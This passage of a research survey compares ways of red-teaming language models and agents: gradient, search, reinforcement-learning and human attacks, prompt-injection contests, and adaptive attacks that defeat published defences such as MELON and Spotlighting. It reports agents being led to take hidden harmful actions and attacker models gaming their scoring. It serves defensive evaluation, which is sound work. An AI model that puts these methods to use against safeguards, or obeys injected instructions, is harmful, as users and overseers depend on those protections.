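∇*R*(θ) ≈ (1/*b*) Σ *r*(*x*ᵢ) ∇log *A*_θ(*x*ᵢ)

Here *A*_θ(*x*) is the probability that an attacker with weights θ writes prompt *x*, *r*(*x*) is the reward that prompt earned, and the sum runs over a batch of *b* prompts. Each update makes the attacker more likely to write the prompts that earned high rewards. The gradient in the formula is taken with respect to the attacker's weights. The update depends on the target only through *r*(*x*), which the tester gets by sending the prompt to the target and scoring the result.

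Chen's team trained a small network to replace a few tokens in a request. To save money, they trained it on Llama Guard 4, an open safety classifier, using the classifier's confidence as the reward, and then tried the edited requests on chat models. The trained attacker used fewer queries than PAIR in all six settings and got more unsafe replies in four. In a separate test on classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, it cut accuracy to about 2% within 20 queries. These counts exclude training queries, which the team regards as cheap because they trained on offline models, but an attacker who had to train on a commercial model would have to pay for them.

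OpenAI has trained an attacker, GPT-Red, on a much larger scale. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that this took about as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest post-training jobs. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI rewards the internal model for causing a valid failure, such as a successful prompt injection. It also trains a group of defender models, which it rewards for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improve, the old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones. OpenAI could have computed gradients from its own models' weights, but for this project it built an attacker that sends prompts and reads replies.

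### Evolutionary search and repeated sampling

Evolutionary search scores a population of prompts, drops the worst, and makes new ones by combining parts of the survivors or altering them. The score can be a token probability or a judge's grade, so some versions need only the model's text output. The number of queries is the population size times the number of generations, so 100 prompts over 50 generations take 5,000 queries.

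AutoDAN, a well-known method of this kind, starts from human-written prompts. In earlier results that Nurlanov and colleagues reproduce, it succeeded on 90.2% of requests to Vicuna but 2.4% of those to Llama 2. One likely reason is that splicing prompts can improve one that nearly works but helps little when every starting prompt fails badly.

Repeated sampling is cruder still. The tester sends many variations of a request, with small random changes of wording or spelling, and stops when one succeeds. Hughes and colleagues called this "best-of-n jailbreaking" in 2024. It requires only the model's text output and a judge to decide whether a try succeeded, and it doesn't use the results of earlier tries to choose later ones. If each try has a 2% chance of success, the tester needs 149 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success. This assumes that every request is equally hard, which is rarely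 true. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite a method in which a language model rephrases requests persuasively. On Llama 2 7B-chat, it succeeded on 46% of requests with one try and 92% with ten. If each request had a 46% chance every time, ten tries would have succeeded on 99.8% of them. Some requests are evidently much harder than average, and more sampling is a slow way to succeed on those.

### What human testers add

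A person can work out why a model refused and plan several messages ahead. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a study of a month-long public contest, shows a participant leading a medical assistant through a conversation until it disclosed another patient's records. People also understand what would do damage in a given setting. Marking an email as read is not alarming in itself, but if an agent does it, the owner may miss a contract deadline. An automatic search can pursue a harmful goal like this once someone has thought of it.

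That contest, in March and April 2025, drew almost 2,000 participants, who made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The organisers then built a test set of 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. They succeeded on 20% to 60% of tasks with one attack per task, depending on the model, and on nearly all tasks for most models when they used ten.

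A later contest shows more clearly how people attack agents, and the limits of testing with human attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the contest that NIST described. The security company Gray Swan ran it for three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent uses tools such as a calendar or a shop, in 15 it works on code, and in 8 it operates a screen with mouse and keyboard. Participants controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as a product review or a comment in a file. They had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and hide it from the user. In most scenarios a program checked the action and a language model graded the agent's final message for concealment. The website gave the models false names,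 different for each participant, so that nobody could target a particular developer.

Without using gradients, the 464 participants broke all 13 models, succeeding in 8,648 of 271,588 distinct attempts, or about one in 31. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates mix experts with beginners, so the share of scenarios that at least one participant broke is a better measure of worst-case robustness. That share was 13 of 37 for Opus 4.5 and all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (these figures exclude four pilot scenarios). Successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts until the end, so the participants had not run out of attacks that worked.

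The organisers made some things easier than in practice by letting participants see the conversation so far and know exactly which action to aim for. Participants had only one turn per attempt, and most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off. The models date from 2025, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the contest through August 2026.

Skill was very uneven. The 50 busiest participants accounted for about 88% of the attempts and of the successes. The most widely useful attack, a template that told the agent it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and all 63 copies came from one person. Without that person, a test with 400 people could have missed it. Many successful attacks also failed when the organisers ran them again on the same model. Money was less of a problem. The prizes came to under five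 dollars per successful attack, although that leaves out the organisers' work and the cost of running the models.

OpenAI later rebuilt the arena and used GPT-Red to attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios GPT-Red had not trained on. It succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human testers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. Both figures come from OpenAI, and GPT-Red had trained on a great many similar tasks, so the gap is partly due to that training. Still, a query-based attacker can now do much of what human testers do and repeat it on demand.

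### Weak attackers and unreliable judges

The result of a query attack depends on the models that carry it out. Hofer and colleagues ran TAP with GPT-5 as the attacker, then with the smaller GPT-5-mini. With the smaller model, the success rate on Qwen3-4B fell from 44.6% to 36.6% when the attacker tailored each injection to a single task, and from 45.2% to 10.7% when it had to write one injection that worked across many tasks. A developer who tested only with the smaller model would have underestimated the success rate of these multi-task injections by a factor of about four.

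Some attacker models also refuse the task. In the team's first runs with GPT-5-mini, about 47% of failed searches ended in an empty injection or a refusal. Some injections warned the target not to trust them. After the team presented the task as a defensive security test and marked down refusals, the figure fell to about 23%.

The judge was no more reliable. On Qwen3-4B it recognised every successful attack, but only 52.3% of the attacks it passed had worked. In this experiment the errors only wasted effort, because AgentDojo has programs that check whether the agent sent the email or moved the money. Jailbreak tests usually have no such check, and a long search makes a false success more likely. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of failures, 100 failed attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. Andriushchenko and colleagues report 100% success on Claude 2.1 after up to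 100 restarts, and warn that the judge made several such errors on that model.

Testers can make up for weak attackers and lenient judges without gradients, by using a stronger attacker and checking the successes by hand.

### Blocked accounts and missing information

Developers can limit how many queries an account may send, or close the account. A developer who has asked for a test can lift the limit for the tester, so these controls mostly hinder real attackers. They probably hinder some attacks more than others, since thousands of near-identical prompts ending in gibberish are easier to spot than a hundred plausible emails. If a test stops because the developer closes the account, its result reflects the account controls as well as the model, and holds only while attackers cannot open new accounts.

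Developers also decide what a query returns. Andriushchenko and colleagues could not run random search on the Claude models they attacked because Anthropic did not provide token probabilities for them. They had to reuse attacks developed on GPT-4 or use a feature that let customers write the start of the reply. Two earlier attacks on OpenAI's models stopped working after OpenAI changed a setting they relied on. GPT-4 Turbo did return probabilities, but they differed between identical queries, which makes it harder to tell whether a change to the prompt has helped.

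Developers can solve much of this by cooperating with evaluators, without handing over weights. For the Arena, Dziemian and colleagues asked developers to switch off the filters that normally surround their models, and so tested the models alone. Casper and colleagues had listed being unable to separate a filter from its system as one of the drawbacks of black-box access.

### Attacks that nobody thinks of

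The objection that people and language models try only what occurs to them is harder to answer. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two automated tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 tasks for Qwen3-4B. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks with 7,132 working attacks, and RL-Hammer broke 33.39% with 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each collection and then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks chosen for their weakness. The most successful attack hijacked the model trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 tasks, compared with 11 for the model trained on RL-Hammer's. The numbers are small, though the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers think that a tool that finds one working trick keeps rewording it, so thousands of successful attacks may exploit only a handful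 of weaknesses.

GPT-Red may have a similar limit. An early version produced text imitating a model's own reasoning, which fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, Help Net Security reports, but participants in the spring 2025 contest had already used the same idea. OpenAI has since trained its models on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. That low rate is to be expected after training against the same attacker, and about 3.8% of a stronger set of injections still succeed, according to The Decoder.

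Random search can find the kind of gibberish that Casper and colleagues expect query testers to miss, because it changes tokens at random instead of writing prompts. It needs token probabilities but not gradients. Their objection therefore applies most to testers who can see only the model's text output, and a developer could largely answer it by giving those testers token probabilities.

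## The case that knowing the defence matters more than gradients

Some researchers think a tester's access to the model matters less than what the tester does with it. They trust a robustness claim only if the defence has withstood an attacker who knew how it worked, designed an attack around it and put substantial resources into running that attack, whether with gradients, queries or people. *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr and colleagues released in October 2025 and later published at the USENIX Security conference, makes this case most fully. Two of the co-authors, Carlini and Tramèr, had used gradients to break image defences, but for language models the team now recommends attacks that work directly on text.

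### Kerckhoffs' principle

The idea comes from cryptography. In 1883, August Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). One was that a cipher system should stay secure even if the enemy steals it, and another was that its keys should be easy to change. Many people have to handle a cipher system, so its design is likely to leak, and replacing it takes far longer than replacing a key. Claude Shannon later shortened the rule about stolen systems to "the enemy knows the system".

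Researchers applied the rule to machine learning well before chatbots. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), on an older kind of classifier, lists what an attacker might know, including the training data, the features and the learning algorithm. A classifier may look more secure if the tester assumes the attacker knows little of this, but the extra security lasts only while those details stay secret. Carlini and colleagues extend the rule to attackers who can only send queries, since even then a designer cannot count on keeping the method of defence secret. They allow a defence to draw fresh random numbers each time it runs, as long as the attacker knows how it draws them.

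Knowing the defence can help a tester who has only a text box. Suppose the developer of the quiz assistant adds a filter that blocks any message containing the word "answer". A tester who knows about the filter can ask which box to tick. Without that knowledge, a tester may spend the whole test trying different reasons for wanting the answer, and then report that the assistant is robust.

Kerckhoffs's principle does not settle whether testers need gradients. People who favour white-box testing count the weights among the things an attacker may learn. Nasr and colleagues cite the principle for a different assumption, that the attacker knows the design and has enough computing power.

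### Testers who had gradients and still failed

The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 show that knowledge helps even when access is the same. The designers had all claimed robustness to white-box attack, so they could compute the same gradients as Tramèr and colleagues.

One of these defences ran two checks on each image. It flagged the image if adding random noise changed the classifier's output much, or if a gradient attack needed too many steps to change the label. To pass both checks, an altered image had to be stable under noise but still close to the point where the label changes. The designers tested the defence with a gradient attack that combined four separate goals in one loss and was unlikely to achieve all four at once. Tramèr's team first made an image that fooled the classifier with high confidence, then moved it back towards the original in stages until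 it passed both checks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, fell to 0%, and the defence detected none of the attacks.

The team also compared its results with those of AutoAttack, then the best automatic package of attacks, which other researchers had run on four of the same defences. On two of them, AutoAttack succeeded only partly, while the team's attacks succeeded completely. Tramèr and colleagues add that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it, so surviving a well-known attack proves little. But the team's own attacks mostly used gradients too, so the results show that gradients are not enough, but not that testers can do without them.

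### One loop, twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models. They describe every attack as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores them by trying them on the defended system, selects the promising ones, and updates its method of proposing more. They ran four versions:

- **Gradients.** GCG proposes token swaps and scores them by the model's loss.
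- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacker model makes five attempts at a case, revising after each one, in 32 separate sessions. Training then adjusts its weights towards whatever scored well.
- **Search.** Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts, eight at a time, and another model grades the results from 1 to 10. The search may send up to 800 queries per case.
- **People.** Contestants carry out all four steps by hand.

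For each defence, the team chose the attack it expected to work best. The reinforcement-learning attacker also received the methods section of the paper that described the defence. The team checked successes by hand because attackers sometimes learned to exploit the scoring. Against StruQ, for example, the attacker earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing about the defence.

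| Defence | How it works | Automated attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to block jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| RPO | As above | Gradients | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
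| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Reinforcement learning | Every case tried |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Search | 90% or more for each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the input distracts a model from repeating a secret | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
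| MELON | Runs the model again on a neutral task and compares tool calls | Search | 95% |

The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Against MetaSecAlign, which the agents in *Claudini* also attacked, AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2%, compared with 96% for the search. The attacks needed little originality, and the team noticed no completely new strategy when looking over the search results.

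Most of the defences added little protection. The search succeeded in every case on undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.3-70B, and still succeeded in 99% of cases with Spotlighting. Fixed attacks succeeded only 1% of the time against Spotlighting, but that figure comes from running Spotlighting on top of MetaSecAlign. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same fixed template succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so even a static test would have shown that Spotlighting did almost nothing there. PIGuard did better than the other detectors, but it also blocked ordinary work, reducing the share of normal tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

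GPT-5 Mini was more resistant than the headline figures suggest. The fixed template never worked on it, and the search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence and in 47% with Spotlighting. The team believes a larger budget would break the model too, but did not test this.

The team used gradients only against RPO. It considers current gradient attacks on text unreliable, because the number of possible inputs is vast and a small wording change can shift the model's behaviour unpredictably. It therefore recommends reinforcement learning, search and human testers. Its own data only slightly support this advice, since the one gradient attack it ran came within two points of reinforcement learning.

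### What knowledge added against MELON

MELON is the clearest example, because the search method stayed the same but its success rate on Llama-3.3-70B rose from 76% to 95% once it used information about the defence.

*MELON* (2025) tests its defence on 629 cases with four fixed attack templates and reports average attack success rates of 0.24% on GPT-4o and 1.27% on Llama-3.3-70B. It leaves out white-box attacks on the grounds that most agents run on commercial models whose weights attackers can't obtain. That is a reason to leave out gradients, but not adaptive attacks that use only queries, and one such attack broke MELON.

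The uninformed search found, by chance, injections that took effect in the real run and not in the neutral one. The informed search targeted that difference and soon produced it. The search always succeeded on the undefended model, so the failures can be attributed to MELON, which stopped about 24% of attacks by an uninformed attacker and 5% by an informed one. Most of its protection therefore depended on the attacker's ignorance. Rewording the neutral task would probably not restore much of that protection, because the two runs would still have different tasks.

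These figures also show that switching from a fixed template to a search helped more than knowing about the defence. In the team's tests against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, the template succeeded 23% of the time. An uninformed search added 53 percentage points, and telling the search about the defence added another 19. The first gain combines two changes, since the search could both learn from its failures and try far more often. The second gain is about 15 of the 80 cases, and the team says the search's results vary a good deal between runs.

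### The human contest

Over 500 people entered the team's contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges built from AgentDojo tasks. Participants wrote an injection, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again.

The search had also attacked 29 of the same scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and a defence. The fixed template succeeded on none of them and the search on 69%, while each scenario was broken by at least one participant. Nasr and colleagues conclude that automated tests cannot yet replace people.

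A developer who hires one expert can't expect the crowd's 100%, though, because a crowd is more likely than a single tester to break any given scenario. If 100 people each have an independent 5% chance of breaking a scenario, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%. The search ran only once on each scenario, and the team expects that several runs would have done much better. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search.

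The contest is also awkward evidence for the importance of knowing the defence. Participants broke everything even though the organisers hid the models' names and did not tell them that there might be a defence. They could adapt their attacks because they saw what the agent did, but nobody had given them the design.

Participants may still have had to work harder because they lacked details of the defence. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of attempts succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. With GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, the success rate did not fall (1.9% without MELON and 2.4% with it). The team advises companies to give human testers details of every defence in the system.

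### Separating knowledge from persistence and access

Nasr and colleagues set out to show that current evaluations are misleading, and they warn against comparing success rates across defences. They followed each defence's original test where they could, so the success rates of 100% against Circuit Breakers and 71% against PIGuard come from different tasks. They also chose the most promising attack for each defence, which is a sensible way to break it but doesn't show how the other attacks would have done.

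The team did not vary access while holding everything else fixed. Even on RPO, the two attacks differed in how they proposed inputs, how much they knew about the defence, and their use of gradients. Some gradient-free attacks also needed more than text. The reinforcement-learning attacks on RPO and Circuit Breakers used the probability of a target text in their scoring, and the search against the detectors used the detectors' confidence. A customer with an ordinary chat window could not have run those attacks in the same way.

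An adaptive attacker also gets more tries than a fixed list of attacks, and extra tries alone raise the success rate. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, ran attackers that change their approach after seeing a defender's replies. The success rate was 0% to 1% when they counted only the attacker's first turn, but comparing this with the rate over all turns can't show whether the attackers learned from the replies or just had more tries. *AgentRedBench* (2026) separates the two by comparing one attempt, the same injection repeated three times, and three attempts that adapt to earlier results. When the injected text contained an explicit instruction, adapting beat repeating by only about 4 percentage points. *AgentRedBench* describes this setting as less fair because the instruction strengthens a fixed injection, and the gap was wider without it.

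*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) re-tested some of the same defences and also found large gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks. On a version of Qwen3-4B, fixed attacks had low success rates against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks that used only queries succeeded up to 50% of the time. The gap partly reflects the test's design, since the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive ones covered a subset of 40 that the paper describes as vulnerable.

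An attacker doesn't always need to know the defence. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a search run without access to the text of the defensive prompt protecting GPT-4.1-mini. Within 50 queries, it found an attack that got past the prompt every time. A similar search failed 900 times out of 900 against Claude Sonnet 5, but it used GPT-4.1-mini to write the attacks, and Hofer and colleagues had found that a weaker attacker model can make a target look much safer than it is. The attack on GPT-4.1-mini no longer worked in later tests, and the researchers could not identify why.

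### Newer models and defences outside the model

The models that Nasr and colleagues attacked date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to break. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tests Gemini Flash 3.6, together with Google's filters around it, on the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios. An attack from an existing tool broke 2 scenarios, and the researchers' own adaptive attacker broke 6 with 25 queries. Nasr and colleagues' search broke at least half of the scenarios on the undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro within 13 queries, though the comparison is rough because the attackers differ. The researchers do not consider the problem solved, because more capable attacker models broke more of the defenders they tested. A developer who reports a low success rate therefore has to say which model wrote the attacks, and the figure may go out of date when a better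 attacker model appears.

Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make an agent commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted text. CaMeL, one such defence, would have stopped the attack in most of their scenarios, since the injected text could not change which tools the agent called. The team objects that such defences suit only some tasks and make agents less useful, and suggests testing them on tasks where the plan has to depend on what the agent reads. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol for testing CaMeL and similar systems with an attacker who knows the policy, but leaves open whether they would survive a strong attack.

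Some evidence suggests that checks outside the model can survive adaptive attacks. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from models under nine defence configurations. It eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. The one that held was a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each reply before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. A program can check for a secret the developer knows in advance, but few of the harms covered by jailbreak tests are so easy to specify.

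### Whether real attackers know the defence

Developers of commercial systems can object that outsiders rarely know how a defence works. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for Uber's customer-facing agents. The researchers consider the most practical threat model for such products, and their main one, to be a malicious customer who can send unlimited queries and knows roughly what the agent is for, but can't see its system prompts or internal logic. If they are right, a test by a fully informed attacker overstates the danger from most customers, much as a white-box test does.

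Kerckhoffs would answer that the design will eventually leak. This seems likely for published defences, because anyone can read the paper. A private list of rules, which a developer can change as easily as a key, is less certain to leak. But an attacker with unlimited queries may be able to infer the rules from what the filter blocks.

Developers can also limit a robustness claim to the kind of attacker they tested. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) describes a jailbreak defence that adds a rule to the prompt layer. It distinguishes attackers who don't know there is a defence, those who know there is one but not its rule, and those who know the rule and can tune their attack to it. Its experiments use fixed attacks, so they measure robustness only against attackers who are unaware of the defence. The paper claims no robustness against someone who knows the rule.

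## Does the gradient help an attack on text?

Researchers largely agree that gradients make attacks on images more efficient, but they disagree about text. GCG, an attack on text, uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps, so a tester can measure what the gradient adds by drawing the candidate swaps at random and leaving the rest of the search unchanged. Three teams have run such tests on small open models, and none found a clear benefit from the gradient.

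### Text-only search against gradient search

Hofer and colleagues compared TAP, which uses only the target's text, with GCG on AgentDojo's simulated agents. They paired five user tasks with four harmful goals in each of the benchmark's four settings (office work, banking, travel and team chat), for a total of 80 pairs. For each pair, they ran each attack four times from different starting points and tried every resulting injection six times. AgentDojo's programs checked whether the agent had done what the attacker wanted.

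GCG adjusted 30 tokens, half before the attacker's instruction and half after it, to make the agent open its reply by agreeing to the harmful action. It ran for 800 steps with 256 candidates per step, or about 205,000 forward passes. TAP used GPT-5 to write its injections and tried about 105 at most. Against Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded 44.6% of the time with injections tailored to a single task and 45.2% with injections meant to work across many tasks. GCG succeeded 23.0% and 24.1% of the time, respectively.

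TAP was also quicker. A single-task run took about 0.6 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for GCG, and a multi-task run took 2.4 hours, compared with 21.9. These times understate how much computation TAP used, because GPT-5 ran on OpenAI's servers.

The result is good evidence that a tester can do without gradients, but it doesn't show how much gradients help, because the two attacks differ in almost every way. GPT-5 could write a plausible order from an administrator, while GCG surrounded a fixed instruction with near-gibberish. TAP's multi-task advantage also depended on GPT-5. With the weaker GPT-5-mini, multi-task TAP's success rate was 10.7%, less than half of GCG's, although single-task TAP stayed ahead. In the office setting, multi-task GCG did at least as well as TAP even when TAP used GPT-5.

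### Taking the gradient out of the search

Hofer's team also ran a version of GCG that picked its swaps at random instead of from the gradient's shortlist, with the same settings and the same number of steps and candidates. They tested it on the office and team-chat tasks, which make up 40 of the 80 pairs. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. Over four runs, the random version broke about 67% of these pairs at least once, and the gradient version about 50%. The difference of about seven pairs is too small to conclude that random swaps are better, but a large benefit from the gradient would probably have been visible.

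The placement of the tokens and the choice of target output made more difference. On the office tasks, GCG succeeded about 14% of the time with tokens on both sides of the instruction, 8% with all of them before it and 3% with all of them after it. In another small test, aiming for a sentence of agreement worked about 13% of the time, while aiming for the exact tool command worked about 5%.

Nurlanov and colleagues ran a similar comparison for jailbreaks. They gave GCG and a plain version of their own method, RAILS, the same budget on Llama 2 7B: a 20-token suffix, 250,000 evaluations of the loss and one final attempt per request. Plain RAILS makes random swaps and keeps the best candidate from each batch. A trained classifier judged the full replies. Plain RAILS succeeded on 42% of requests, plus or minus 4 points, and GCG on 45%, plus or minus 5. The ranges overlap, so the gradient may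 have helped by a few points for this model and budget, but not by a large amount.

The full version of RAILS reached 80%, for reasons that have little to do with gradients. Both searches try to make the model open its reply in a certain way, but a model can produce that opening and then refuse. The quiz assistant might write "The answer to question four is" and go on to say that it can't share answers. The suffix with the lowest loss therefore doesn't always work. RAILS keeps every suffix it has tried and picks 100 of them at the end, half for their low loss and half from different points in the search. It then gets the model's full reply to each and uses a classifier to find the ones that succeeded. The full method allows up to 20 final attempts per request, but it still succeeded on 78% with only one. Removing its special loss function left it at 77%, so the selection step accounts for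 most of the improvement.

GCG could use the same selection step, so the gap between 80% and 45% is evidence that testers should check full replies, not evidence against gradients. In a related approach, *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) keeps GCG's gradient-guided optimiser but changes how the attack retains, selects and continues suffixes from several short searches. Researchers have made much of their progress with GCG by changing parts of the attack other than the gradient. The paper's survey of earlier improvements lists new target replies, better starting points and different positions for the tokens.

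### A white-box attack that dropped its gradients

The largest difference comes from *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* by Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *RL-ATTACK*. To build the strongest white-box attack they could, they started from an improved version of GCG and removed its gradients. They argue that many defences have no usable gradient, and that the gradient contributes little to GCG anyway.

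The researchers attacked Llama 3 8B-Instruct behind a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model assigns very low probability, including most gibberish. They ran the attack on 50 harmful requests for 100 steps, with up to 512 candidates per step, and repeated the test three times. Then they changed one component at a time.

| Version of the attack | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average success |
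|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete attack, without gradients | 90% | 88% | 86% | 88.0% |
| Gradients restored | 42% | 82% | 4% | 42.7% |
| Every search starts from the same suffix | 46% | 32% | 30% | 36.0% |
| Tokens in the search don't match those in the test | 16% | 4% | 8% | 9.3% |
| Search ignores the filter | 2% | 0% | 22% | 8.0% |

Restoring the gradients halved the average, but the three runs ranged from 4% to 82%. The standard error of that average is about 23 points, so the true drop from using gradients could be much smaller or larger than the table shows. The attack normally starts each search from the suffix it found for the previous request, so one poor early search could have spoiled many later ones. This may explain the spread.

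The choice of defence may also have disadvantaged gradient-based attacks. A filter that either passes or blocks a message gives no useful gradient, like the rounding defences for images. Swaps chosen using the chat model's gradient may produce exactly the kind of text that the filter blocks. The result is strong evidence that gradients can weaken an attack when a tester uses them without accounting for the whole system, but weaker evidence about undefended models.

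The absolute success rates are probably too high, because the team's judge counts any reply without refusal wording as a success. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared this type of judge with GPT-4o, which they used to check replies for harmful content. On the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, the measured success rate was 93.3% with the refusal-wording judge and 62.6% with GPT-4o.

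Ignoring the filter lowered the attack's success rate by 80 points, a far larger change than restoring the gradients made. A tester who searched against the chat model alone would have reported that the system resisted 92% of attacks. This supports the view that knowing the defence matters more than having gradients, and the comparison holds the model, the requests and the budget constant. The mismatch in tokens lowered the success rate by nearly as much. A search may settle on a sequence of tokens whose text the model's software splits differently when someone types it, sometimes because of a single extra space. Hofer's team guarded against this by rejecting any candidate that changed when converted to text and back.

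In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026), Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues tested how accurate the gradient needs to be. They fitted a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the model's internal states, and used the prediction in place of the real gradient to shortlist swaps. GCG still chose among the shortlisted candidates by their true loss. On requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, GCG succeeded against Qwen2.5-3B 49.4% of the time with exact gradients and 50.9% with predicted ones. The rates were 17.2% and 19.4% on Llama 2 7B, and 5.0% and 4.4% on Qwen3-4B. All of these differences could be due to chance.

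An exact gradient therefore gave GCG no measurable advantage over a rough one. Ciosek's team did not run GCG with random proposals, so the rough gradient may still have been better than none. A tester with only query access could not have used their method, because they needed real gradients to fit the formula.

### Why an estimate for one token can mislead

GCG shortlists token swaps using a linear estimate. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks with Diversity Guidance* (2024) calls this kind of estimate a first-order Taylor expansion. The estimate assumes that the loss changes in a straight line from one token to the other. But a language model represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and the embeddings of two tokens are more than a tiny distance apart.

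Suppose the input moves from the current token at *t* = 0 to its replacement at *t* = 1, and the loss along the way is 3 − 2*t* + 4*t*². At the start the loss is 3 and the slope is −2, so by linear estimate the swap would lower the loss to 1. The swap actually raises it to 5, which makes the attack worse. The loss falls at first, to 2.75 at *t* = 0.25, but no token exists at that point.

*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes an attack that failed because of this problem. The researchers found embeddings that made reasoning models keep writing until they hit a limit of 4,000 tokens. When they replaced each embedding with the nearest real tokens, the attack consistently failed because even those tokens were too far from the embedding to have the same effect. Nasr and colleagues likewise call gradient attacks on text "brittle" because embeddings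 have to be converted to tokens.

Because GCG measures the true loss of its candidates, it rarely adopts a swap like the one in the example, but it can't recover good swaps that never reached the shortlist. The shortlist holds 256 tokens per position from a vocabulary of 32,000, so it leaves out more than 99% of the vocabulary. GCG would perform like a random search if the estimates were no better than chance, and worse if they tended to miss the best tokens, which may have happened in some of these experiments.

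The estimate also covers only one swap at a time. "I wrote this quiz" may persuade the quiz assistant even if none of its four words would help alone. In that case, a search that changes one token at a time, with or without gradients, would gain nothing by adding the first word. A language model or a person can write the whole sentence at once. This is a likely reason TAP did so well against agents while trying so few candidates. Hofer's team also concludes that the meaning of an injection matters more than the precise choice of tokens.

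### Whether token probabilities are the valuable access

GCG without the gradient still measures the loss of every candidate, which requires the probabilities of output tokens. Those measurements matter. When Ciosek's team tried random suffixes without any search, they succeeded on 5.9% of the HarmBench requests to Qwen2.5-3B, compared with about 50% for GCG with or without the gradient. The comparison favors GCG, however, because it tried a great many suffixes per request and the random method tried only one.

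A random baseline can also differ from GCG in more than its lack of gradients. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compares GCG with RandomToken, which replaces the entire suffix at every step and stops if the model makes a mistake. RandomToken never builds on a suffix that nearly worked, so if it does worse than GCG, the cause could be the lack of gradients or the lack of feedback from earlier tries.

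A wider set of results that Nurlanov and colleagues collected seems to favour token probabilities strongly. The figures are success rates on HarmBench.

| Method | What it gets from the model | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Text | 9.8% | 24.4% |
| TAP | Text | 7.3% | 2.4% |
| BEAST | Token probabilities | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| Random search with a handwritten template | Token probabilities | 82.0% | 95.0% |
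| RAILS | Token probabilities | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| GCG | Token probabilities and gradients | 43.9% | 9.0% |

On Llama 2, the two text-only methods had success rates of 7% to 10%, and GCG reached 44%. The two best methods, which used token probabilities without gradients, reached 82% and 90%. But Nurlanov's team ran only RAILS and took the other figures from earlier papers, so the methods did not have equal budgets. RAILS could make 20 final attempts per request, and Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search started from a carefully handwritten template.

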